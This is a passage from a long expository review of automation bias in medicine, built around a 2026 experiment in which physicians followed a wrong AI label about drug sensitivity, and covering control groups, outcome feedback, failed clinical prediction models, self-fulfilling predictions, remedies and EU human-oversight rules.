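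A related experiment, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), included a group that saw advice with no source label. People rated the same AI advice higher in quality when it was labelled as coming from an expert than when it had no label (d = 0.47, close to a medium effect), which shows that the expert label raised the ratings. Without the unlabelled group, a gap between the "expert" and "AI" groups could equally mean that the AI label had lowered ratings.

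The source may also matter less than the message. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice modestly more credible when it seemed to come from a licensed nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. The label in the July 2026 study was very intuitive. Doctors know that patients respond differently to drugs, and nothing about the invented disease gave them reason to doubt that some people were more sensitive to its treatment.

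Two of Vinas and colleagues' own findings also suggest that attributing the labels to an AI made little difference. The laypeople in the 2025 study followed the labels although nobody had mentioned AI, and in Experiment 1 the physicians' opinions of AI did not clearly predict which of them followed the labels.

The 2025 study can't serve as a control group because its participants were not physicians. If physicians are harder to mislead than laypeople but an AI label is more persuasive than an anonymous one, the two differences could have cancelled out and produced a similar gap in the ratings. The studies on trust are also limited because they mostly measured how credible people found a piece of advice, and people can say they trust an AI less and still do what it suggests.

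On present evidence, the physicians probably followed the label because it was an official-looking statement about how patients would respond, and would also have followed it from another source. Vinas and colleagues write that the presence of an AI recommendation "could increase the problem" of wrong classifications. However, the physicians in Denmark gave an AI less weight than an equally accurate test, so the word "AI" could also have reduced the problem.

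### Control groups that would settle the question

In both experiments, every physician saw a wrong label and every label came from an AI. The experiments can therefore show that the label had an effect, because the same physicians treated and rated the two groups of patients differently. They can't show how much of this effect was due to the AI. That would take additional groups of physicians, assigned at random to the same sixty patients with a different introduction:

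| What the physicians read | What a comparison with the original group would show |
|---|---|
| Patients belong to "group A" or "group B", with no claim about the drug | How much depends on what the label means, and how much on dividing patients at all |
| The same wrong label, with no source | Whether naming an AI adds to or takes away from the label's influence |
| The same wrong label, from a panel of specialists | Whether physicians follow an AI more than they follow people |
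| A correct label from an AI | Whether the recoveries changed the physicians' judgments |
| A correct label from a panel of specialists | Together with the other groups, whether a machine's error is harder to notice than a person's |

The study's title refers to doctors and algorithms, and the comparison between an AI and a panel of specialists matters most to whether that title fits. If both labels produced an 18.5-point gap between the ratings, the result would be about classifications in general, and "automation bias" would be the wrong name for it. If the specialists' label produced a larger gap, hospitals would have more reason to worry about old paper categories than about new software.

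Even a larger gap with the AI label would not quite prove automation bias. Physicians might reasonably believe that an AI can predict drug response better than a panel of specialists can, and a careful learner who believed this would also end up with a larger gap. Comparing each source's wrong label with its correct one would help distinguish the two explanations. If physicians rated the drug much more evenly when the specialists' label was wrong than when it was right, but gave about the same ratings whether the AI's label was right or wrong, they would have learned from their patients only when the label came from specialists. Measuring their trust in each source at the start would show whether they had a good reason for the difference.

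Other studies have used designs of this kind. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment on financial advice in which one group saw the true source of each piece of advice, one saw no source and one saw a false source. In medicine, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares critical care physicians who saw AI advice with those who did not. It also records whether physicians chose a treatment the AI had mentioned, one close to it or something else, which can show whether advice shifted a decision without determining it.

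The main obstacle is the number of physicians. In Experiment 1, the gap between a physician's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Researchers would need roughly 130 physicians in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI label widens the average gap by half its observed size, or about 9 points. Detecting an effect half as large would take about 510 per group. Testing whether a machine's error is harder to notice than a person's requires four groups, each with twice as many physicians to detect a difference of the same size. Even a 9-point difference would therefore require more than 1,000 physicians. Comparing only an AI label with a specialists' label would take far fewer, slightly more than Vinas and colleagues recruited for their two experiments, and would require changing one sentence in the instructions.

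## Learning from patient outcomes in real clinics

After each decision, the physicians in the July 2026 study saw whether the patient recovered but were never told whether the AI label had been right. Doctors who use such labels in real clinics usually get the same feedback, which limits what they can learn from experience.

### Verdicts, outcomes and comparisons

Sometimes a doctor can tell from a single test result whether the advice was right. If software marks a shadow on a scan as cancer, and a week later a pathologist examines the tissue and finds nothing wrong, the doctor knows the software made a mistake about that patient.

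The physicians had outcome feedback, meaning they learned what happened to the patients. No single patient's outcome could show whether the label was right, because that would require knowing how the same patient would have done without the drug, which nobody can observe.

The best substitute is to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones under each label, which can show that a label is wrong. The physicians had to make this comparison themselves from sixty separate outcomes.

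### Why people abandon some algorithms and keep others

The difference between verdicts and outcomes helps explain why the physicians kept following a useless label, while people in a well-known series of experiments quickly abandoned a good algorithm. In the first experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to predict from application data how real students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model did the same task. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the students' true ranks. Others saw how well they did themselves, saw both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

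Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's.

These participants found out each time whether the model was right. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, so over 15 predictions they saw about 15 mistakes. The physicians saw no such mistakes. People may well react strongly to errors they can see but miss an error that shows up only across many cases.

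That explanation fits both results, but the experiments differ in other ways. Dietvorst and colleagues tested mostly young adults, who had money at stake and chose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. A direct test would give physicians the same sixty patients and, after each decision, show half the physicians what would have happened under the other choice. A computer program can provide this information, which isn't available in a real clinic.

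Recent experiments with AI assistants also suggest that it is important for people to find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an assistant. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answers to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant with the bad record was no less persuasive, at 48% compared with 38% for the one with the good record.

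Showing people the correct answers did not always stop them from trusting an unreliable assistant. In one of these experiments, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, with the correct answer shown each time, still persuaded 61% of participants to change their minds on a final question they had felt unsure about. The physicians, who knew nothing about Lyndsay syndrome, had even less reason to feel sure of their own judgment.

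People also don't revise their opinion of an AI every time they learn that it was right or wrong. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did grammar, travel-planning and image-question tasks with an AI. After each of 30 trials they learned whether the AI had been correct, and then estimated how likely it was to be correct in future. The estimate did not change in 67% of cases. When it did change, it generally moved in the right direction and by close to the amount implied by Bayes' rule. Biswas and colleagues warn that people who gave the same estimate may still have changed their beliefs, since they may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report a small shift.

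Practice can help when each answer is clearly right or wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and they improved over repeated trials even when the AI's confidence signals were distorted or inverted. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people revise their judgments after an AI recommendation. It gave no explicit feedback and found no learning on average. ("DGP" means "data-generating process", which here is whatever produces the AI's advice.) The physicians were somewhere in between, because their feedback was informative only when combined across many patients.

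### How clinics differ from the laboratory

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often delayed, mixed up with other influences or missing. Medicine has all three problems. For example, the prostate cancer test described earlier estimates a man's risk of metastases within ten years, and a hospital may well have replaced the software before his doctor learns whether the cancer spread.

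Clinics also lose track of many patients, who move, change doctors or stop taking the drug without telling anyone. Even carefully run research loses patients. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, collected 18 trials of antipsychotic drugs and had four-week results for only 72% of the patients on the drugs and 61% of those on placebo. If the patients who leave tend to be the ones who are doing badly, the drug looks better than it is.

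Among patients with schizophrenia who stay, the response to treatment also depends on stress at home, drug abuse, homelessness and social isolation. Doctors who withhold a drug often give another treatment instead, which makes patients who didn't get the drug even harder to use as a comparison.

Doctors in real clinics also have advantages that the physicians in the study lacked. Vinas and colleagues mention the patient's history, other illnesses, the course of the disease, the doctor's prior knowledge and a wider choice of actions. Such information can give a doctor reason to doubt a label before anyone has counted recoveries. A low-label patient may have done well on a closely related drug last year, or a colleague may have seen how several such patients did.

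Doctors can sometimes test a drug by comparing the same patient on and off it. If his blood pressure falls when he takes the drug, rises when he stops and falls again when he restarts, that is good evidence that the drug works for him, even if it contradicts the label. This requires a lasting condition and a drug whose effects appear and wear off quickly, so it wouldn't work for an infection that clears up or a cancer that spreads.

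Doctors can also use extra information to explain away outcomes that contradict a wrong label. They might decide that a high-label patient stayed ill because he missed some doses, or that a low-label patient recovered because her case was mild. Either explanation may be true, but a doctor who looks for one only when an outcome contradicts the label may never discover that the label is wrong.

Whether doctors would do better in a clinic therefore depends on the disease. Doctors treating high blood pressure get a reading within weeks and can adjust the treatment, while those treating prostate cancer may wait a decade for one outcome per patient. The experiment gave faster and cleaner feedback than almost any clinic, but it also took away most of what doctors normally use to question a classification.

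### Response predictions that failed on new patients

Wrong predictions about treatment are a real problem. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Many patients don't respond well to these drugs, and doctors would like to know in advance who will. The researchers trained models to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be mild enough after four weeks to count as remission. They had four-week results for 1,513 patients and 217 pieces of information from the start of treatment, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

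They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on patients with remission and its accuracy on patients without remission. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 0.72 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after building it on the other four | 0.54 |

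Models that looked useful in their own trial usually failed in other trials. Only three of the 20 pairings of one trial's model with another trial's patients did better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons: the patients differed too much between trials, the trials did not collect the right information, or the outcomes depended on how each trial was run.

Hieronymus and colleagues have since proposed the simpler explanation that the models had too many useless inputs. With 217 variables and fewer than 1,500 patients, a model can easily fit coincidences rather than real patterns. They used only 33 variables and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60 after training on just 384 patients, and 0.63 with 4,384 patients. On three further trials not used in training, balanced accuracy was 0.68. When they added made-up variables unrelated to the outcome, accuracy fell to about the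 level in the earlier study.

Coutts, Mena and colleagues also had some success in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025). They built one model on 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia and another on 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. The models predicted remission after three months with balanced accuracies of 63.5% and 65.7%. But their performance differed by sex, ethnicity and medication, so these averages could hide worse predictions for some patients.

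So the failure was not inevitable, but the improvement is modest. Hieronymus and colleagues call their results "far from being clinically useful" and suspect that part of the accuracy may be trivial, since patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

A model could also be good at predicting remission and still be almost useless for identifying who is "highly sensitive" to a drug. Among the patients in the 18 trials who had four-week results, 36% of those on antipsychotics were in remission, compared with 31% of those on placebo. If the two groups were comparable, most of the patients who reached remission on a drug would have done so without it. The drugs may still help in ways that this strict measure doesn't capture.

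### How many patients a doctor would need

Suppose a clinic used one of the failed models to label patients as likely or unlikely to reach remission. About 34% of the patients in the five trials reached it. If the model is equally good at recognizing both kinds of patient, a balanced accuracy of 0.72 means that 57% of the "likely" patients and 17% of the "unlikely" ones reach remission. At 0.54, the figures are 38% and 31%. The "likely" patients still reach remission slightly more often, so a doctor who expects the label to work may see nothing wrong.

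A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to tell two recovery rates apart:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n is the number of patients in each group. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting one that exists.

Suppose a label means that 70% of treated high-label patients recover, compared with 50% of treated low-label patients. The formula gives

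7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25)/0.04 ≈ 90

so a doctor would need about 90 treated patients under each label to check it. If the label means 70% versus 60%, the number rises to

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24)/0.01 ≈ 350

because halving the difference makes the required number about four times as large.

Even if the label in Experiment 1 had been right, with treated patients recovering 70% of the time under a high label and 50% under a low one, one physician's patients would rarely have been enough to confirm it. The average physician treated 27 high-label patients and 17 low-label ones, and a statistical test comparing the two groups would have detected the difference only about one time in four. A doctor can reasonably start to doubt a label on weaker evidence than a statistical test requires, but the calculation suggests that one doctor's patients provide little evidence either way.

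A doctor would also need untreated patients under each label to check that both groups do equally well without the drug. If 20% of untreated patients recover, detecting the same 20-point difference in the drug's effect takes about 150 patients in each of the four groups, or about 600 in total.

Checking a label against patient outcomes takes fewer patients when the label predicts a larger difference between groups. If it predicted remission in 57% of one group and 17% of the other, about 20 patients in each group would be enough. But this helps only if doctors know the predicted rates, and the physicians in the study had none to check.

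A doctor who starts two new patients a month on a drug, half of them under each label, would take seven and a half years to treat the 180 patients needed to check a 20-point difference. Treating the 700 needed for a 10-point difference would take almost thirty years. A hospital with thirty such doctors would have the 180 patients in three months and the 700 in about a year, but it would still have to wait for their outcomes.

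### When a prediction makes itself come true

A hospital with enough patients can still have misleading records if the software has already changed how doctors treat people. A self-fulfilling prediction changes treatment so that the outcome appears to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) explains how this can happen even with an accurate model.

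In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new policy they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it, so the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

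The paper gives no survival figures for this example, so the ones below are made up to show the effect:

| | Survive six months before the model | Survive six months after the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60, all treated | 60, all treated |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40, all treated | 20, none treated |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two kinds of patient. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises when twenty more patients die, because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and withholding their treatment made that prediction more accurate. Anyone who checked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

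Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science in Edinburgh, gives a similar hypothetical example in Medical Brief's *AI algorithms in diagnosis could harm patients* (2025). A hospital uses AI to predict recovery after knee replacement. Because physiotherapy is scarce, the hospital gives most of it to patients predicted to recover well. The others get fewer sessions and recover more slowly, as predicted.

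Some doctors already use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help. Withholding treatment may be the right decision, but the patients' later deaths can't confirm it, because patients would probably also die sooner if they didn't get a treatment that would have helped them.

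Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted percentages with actual outcomes. In the example, the original model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 20% now do. Calibration would detect this problem, but it can't distinguish harm from benefit. If a model leads doctors to give effective treatment to high-risk patients, those patients will do better than predicted, so calibration gets worse and the AUC may fall. A hospital could then abandon a model that was saving lives. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that a model can be perfectly calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference.

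Retraining the model on the new records would remove the alarm but not the harm. The updated model would predict that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, which would match the outcomes again and give the centre even more reason to withhold radiotherapy from them. The new records would also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so neither a doctor nor a computer could learn from the records that the treatment helps. The same thing can happen without an earlier model. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by Medical Brief, notes that if doctors have undertreated a group, a model trained on their records will accurately predict poor outcomes for that group and may lead to more undertreatment.

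The label in the July 2026 study was about sensitivity to a drug rather than survival, but it could have misled a hospital in a similar way. Anyone who audited Experiment 1 by comparing only the two groups' overall recovery rates would have approved the label, because physicians had treated the high-label patients more often.

The paper's mathematical results depend on the simplifying assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors treated either everyone or no one before it was introduced. In simulations with these assumptions, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared without extreme treatment effects, but the simulations don't measure how common such predictions are in real hospitals.

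To find out whether a model helps or harms patients, a hospital has to look at their outcomes. It could compare outcomes before and after introducing the model, separately for each important group of patients. In the example, this would reveal the extra deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours. But other things may have changed at the same time, such as staff, drugs or the kind of patients who arrive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore consider the best test to be a cluster randomized trial, which randomly selects the doctors or other caregivers who can use the model. In the example, 60% of patients whose caregivers had the model would die within six months, compared with 50% of patients whose caregivers did not.

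Such a trial tests whether using the software helps patients rather than whether its predictions are right. The cancer model correctly predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would die sooner, but using it still caused deaths. By the same formula, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 patients in each group. A cluster trial needs more because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

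## Ways to help physicians notice wrong advice

Until the results of such a trial are available, doctors have to catch wrong advice themselves. Researchers have tested several ways to help people do this, but mostly with advice that people could check against the case in front of them. These methods may not work for the label in the July 2026 study, because its error showed only across many patients.

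### Deciding before the advice appears

If people anchor on a machine's answer, they should do better when they commit to their own answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by asking laypeople to judge whether defendants were guilty. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

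In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three cases, and a fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. In the third case, its rating contradicted the statements. About half of the participants gave their own judgment before they saw the rating, and 66% of them got the third case right. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment, and 37% of them got the third case right.

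But the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating too, and had to confirm or change their own. After that, only 43% of them were right, which was not significantly better than the other group at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. After everyone had seen the wrong ratings, about 30% of each group got all three of those cases right.

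Judging first led people to better answers, but many then abandoned them. To benefit, a hospital would have to keep the doctor's first answer and act on it, for example by asking a colleague to review every case where the doctor and the software disagree. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and a third party settles disagreements.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Columbia experiment mentioned earlier, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 images. Some saw the AI's suggestion before answering and others after. The two groups were about equally accurate once both had seen the same information.

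Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes physicians who saw the AI first as noticeably more deferential, especially when it gave a written explanation. The preprint counted people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI first. But each of the study's eight conditions had about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four physicians.

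Having physicians judge first would have to be adapted for the July 2026 task. The label was the only information on the screen about a patient, so physicians would have had no basis for guessing the patient's sensitivity beforehand. The program could instead have hidden the label until the physician had decided whether to give the drug. Physicians would then have treated both groups at about the same rate, making the recoveries much easier to compare.

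That would probably narrow the gap between the ratings without closing it. In the 2025 study, a gap remained even when laypeople treated both groups at similar rates. Hiding the label also makes sense only while a hospital doubts its accuracy, because a correct label can't help patients if doctors see it too late.

### Warnings about AI errors

A warning is easier to introduce than a new way of working. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested two kinds of warning in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants imagined being clinicians and sorted tissue samples as positive or negative for Lyndsay syndrome, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong about one mixture of cells, which appeared ten times, and always right about the rest. Participants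 then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, half read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the mixture that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of the published results for two versions of the task.

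| What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

The general warning cut errors by almost half, and people who read it also made fewer errors when they later worked alone. In the first experiment, the information about accuracy didn't make people worse at the samples the AI got right, so they were not simply rejecting its advice. The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help, and people who had the AI and read the warning still made more errors than that group.

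Vicente and Matute also conclude that emphasizing the AI's errors is better than emphasizing its accuracy. The averages differed in that direction, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was far from statistically significant, so the evidence supports telling people about errors more than it supports any particular wording.

Noticing that an AI makes mistakes may not be enough to keep people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who read nothing about accuracy followed the wrong advice most often. They later estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, and no other group came closer to the true figure of 17%.

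These participants could check each recommendation by looking at the cells. A warning could lower physicians' initial trust in the advice, though it can't help them see an error that no single patient reveals. By the earlier calculation for Experiment 1, a careful learner who starts out 90% sure of a label claiming a 20-point difference should finish 69% sure, but one who starts out 50% sure should finish 20% sure. The warning would therefore help even if physicians counted no better than before. But it would also make them doubt correct labels, and they would rarely see enough patients of their own to restore their trust.

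Vinas and colleagues suggest calling the AI experimental, which would presumably work in the same way, but they did not test this. However, the instructions in their study called the drug unproven, and physicians in Experiment 2 still came to believe it worked when it had no effect. Calling the AI experimental might likewise do little to make them examine it.

A test of whether the word "experimental" helps physicians notice wrong advice would need to show some physicians a correct label and others a wrong one, each with and without the word. If the word lowered trust in both labels equally, it would make physicians more suspicious without helping them tell a correct label from a wrong one.

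### Explanations

The software could also give reasons for its advice, so that a doctor can spot a bad one. Xu and colleagues compared four forms of advice, all of which included the AI's prediction. One added only how confident the AI was, one a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, one a set of similar images, and one an explanation written by a language model.

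The researchers first tested these methods on 623 laypeople, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI gave correct advice on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
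| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People followed the AI in every condition, and most of the harm from wrong advice occurred even when the AI gave no explanation. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for a better or worse AI, the explanation would help overall whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But it didn't help people tell good advice from bad, which was its intended purpose.

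For example, the AI misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole really was irregular, so a layperson who checked the explanation against the picture would have found it convincing.

The physicians had a harder task, because they had to name the condition from a wide range of possibilities. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever form it took. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians.

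It may have, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they would have been right about 11.5% of the images that the AI got wrong, even blind trust could not have lowered their accuracy by more than 11.5 points. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the physicians. This comparison has a similar weakness, because someone who ignored the AI completely could easily count as deferential. A person with an 11.5% chance of being right about each image will miss two in a row 78% of the time. Less skilled people miss more images, which would make students look more deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than physicians did.

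Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can order another test or ask a colleague.

The label in the July 2026 study could have come with an explanation, such as that the patient carried a gene variant that makes the body break down the drug slowly. That sounds plausible and could be true, but it would not show that patients with the variant respond better to the drug. A physician would learn more from the evidence behind the label, such as how many patients the developers had studied under each label and how many had recovered with and without the drug.

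### Teaching people to compare

The remedies so far concern the AI, but people can believe in a useless drug, as the physicians in Experiment 2 did, even without an AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, asked whether people make this mistake because they don't try hard enough or because they don't know what to do. Across three experiments, about 600 online volunteers each treated 30 patients with a drug that had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The experiments used no labels or AI. Some participants had a tight budget and others an ample one.

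The first two experiments used money to test whether more effort would reduce the illusion. Participants got £1 for taking part, and some could earn a bonus of up to £2. The bonus fell by two pence for every point by which their rating of the drug differed from the correct answer, zero. In one experiment they learned of the bonus just before giving the rating, and in the other before they saw the first patient. The bonus didn't reduce the illusion in either experiment.

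(The paper prints identical test statistics for the ratings in both experiments. The numbers fit the sample size of the second, so someone probably copied them into the first by mistake. A separate analysis of each experiment moderately favoured no effect of the money.)

The third experiment tested the effect of knowledge. Half of the 200 participants received the usual instructions to heal as many patients as possible and manage the budget. The other half were told to find out whether the drug worked, while also managing the budget. This second group read that people often misjudge this, and that they should compare recovery rates with and without the drug. They also read that if the two rates are the same, the drug isn't working.

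These participants withheld the drug more often and rated it about 0.4 standard deviations lower, though on average they still gave it some credit. The instructions clearly helped people with an ample budget, who would otherwise have treated nearly everyone. For people with a tight budget, the differences were in the same direction but not significant.

Vinas and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the extra untreated patients that people saw, but the published coefficients don't quite support this. The total effect of the instructions on the ratings was −0.197, of which −0.088 did not go through the treatment rate. The remaining −0.109, a little more than half, did, although the paper prints this figure as 0.539. People may therefore also have made better use of the cases they saw. The experiment can't show whether the new goal or the advice on how to reach it made the difference,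 because participants received both together.

General knowledge seems to help less than an instruction about what to do. Planted errors misled physicians in Pakistan even after they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025), people learned that patients had been assigned at random to the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the untreated patients who recovered were healthier to begin with, but learning about it did not significantly change how well people thought the drug worked.

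Advising physicians with a wrong label to withhold a drug more often could backfire. If the average physician in Experiment 1 had treated exactly half of the patients under each label, they would have given about 14 fewer doses of an effective drug, and about seven fewer patients would have recovered. They would also have learned slightly less about treated low-label patients, because they would have treated 15 instead of 17.

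Giving the drug to low-label patients could show that the label is wrong. A physician who treated all 30 of them would have seen about 21 recover. By the same method as before, that is evidence of about 12 to 1 against a label claiming a 20-point difference, compared with 4 to 1 for the average physician. More of the patients would also have recovered. This test works only if both groups would do equally well without the drug, and real side effects could make it a bad idea. Even so, a lesson for physicians should teach them to test the label where they expect it to be right, as well as to see what happens without the drug.

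### Showing the totals

A screen could have shown the physicians a running count, for each label, of how many patients had recovered with and without the drug. Similarly, *Illusions of causality* suggests that governments make sure advertisers present the results for people who did not use a product, because advertisements usually mention only people who used it and got better.

The screen would have to show recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, because overall rates would have made the label look right in Experiment 1. It should also show the number of patients behind each percentage, because the average physician left only three high-label patients untreated. If one of the three recovers, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%.

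With accurate totals, physicians wouldn't have to remember the outcomes, but people can know the right numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion, as they did about the light and the shocks in Ng and colleagues' second experiment. Vinas and colleagues could test the totals by showing them to half of the physicians just before they rate the drug. If the gap in ratings between the labels disappeared in that group, the physicians had been unable to keep track of the outcomes, but if it remained, they had trusted the label over the numbers in front of them.

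### Software that watches the outcomes

If physicians find this kind of counting hard, a computer could do it for them. Language models can read patient records and explain what they find. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models a version of the physicians' task. The researchers wrote 1,000 lists of between 20 and 100 patients, each stating who had received a treatment and who had recovered. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The treatment made no difference in any of the lists, so the correct answer was always 0.

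| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The models were given the whole list and still made the physicians' mistake. They did so for invented diseases as well as real ones, so they weren't just repeating training data about familiar drugs. Carro and colleagues warn that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise the ratings here. They also did not ask the models to reason step by step. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what a language model would do today. It does show that a hospital should test a model on cases with known answers before relying on it for this.

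An ordinary program could do the calculation without a language model, using the method applied earlier to Experiment 1. For example, if the developers claim that 70% of treated high-label patients and 50% of treated low-label patients recover, the program starts with odds of 1 to 1 that low-label patients recover just as often as high-label ones. It updates these odds after each treated low-label patient and raises an alarm when they reach 20 to 1. If the label is wrong in the way it was in Experiment 1, the alarm takes about 36 treated low-label patients on average, roughly as many as two average physicians saw between them. If the label is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the program runs.

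The developers have to state the recovery rates they expect, because the program can't test a label like "highly sensitive" on its own. The program also assumes that the treated patients are typical of their group. If doctors gave the drug only to the healthiest low-label patients, many would recover and the program might flag a correct label as wrong. If doctors followed the label completely, no low-label patients would be treated, so the hospital would have to choose some, preferably at random, to receive the drug anyway.

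## Physician oversight in law, liability and hospital practice

When people worry that a medical AI will make mistakes, a common answer is that a doctor remains in charge. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The AI is sometimes wrong.
2. Its advice goes to a physician, who can reject it before it affects the patient.
3. The physician will notice when the advice is wrong.
4. A physician who notices will act on it.
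5. So wrong advice will rarely harm anyone.

In the July 2026 study, physicians on average went along with a wrong label that they were free to ignore. This is relevant to the assumption that a physician will notice when the AI is wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says of oversight more generally in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

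### Europe's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

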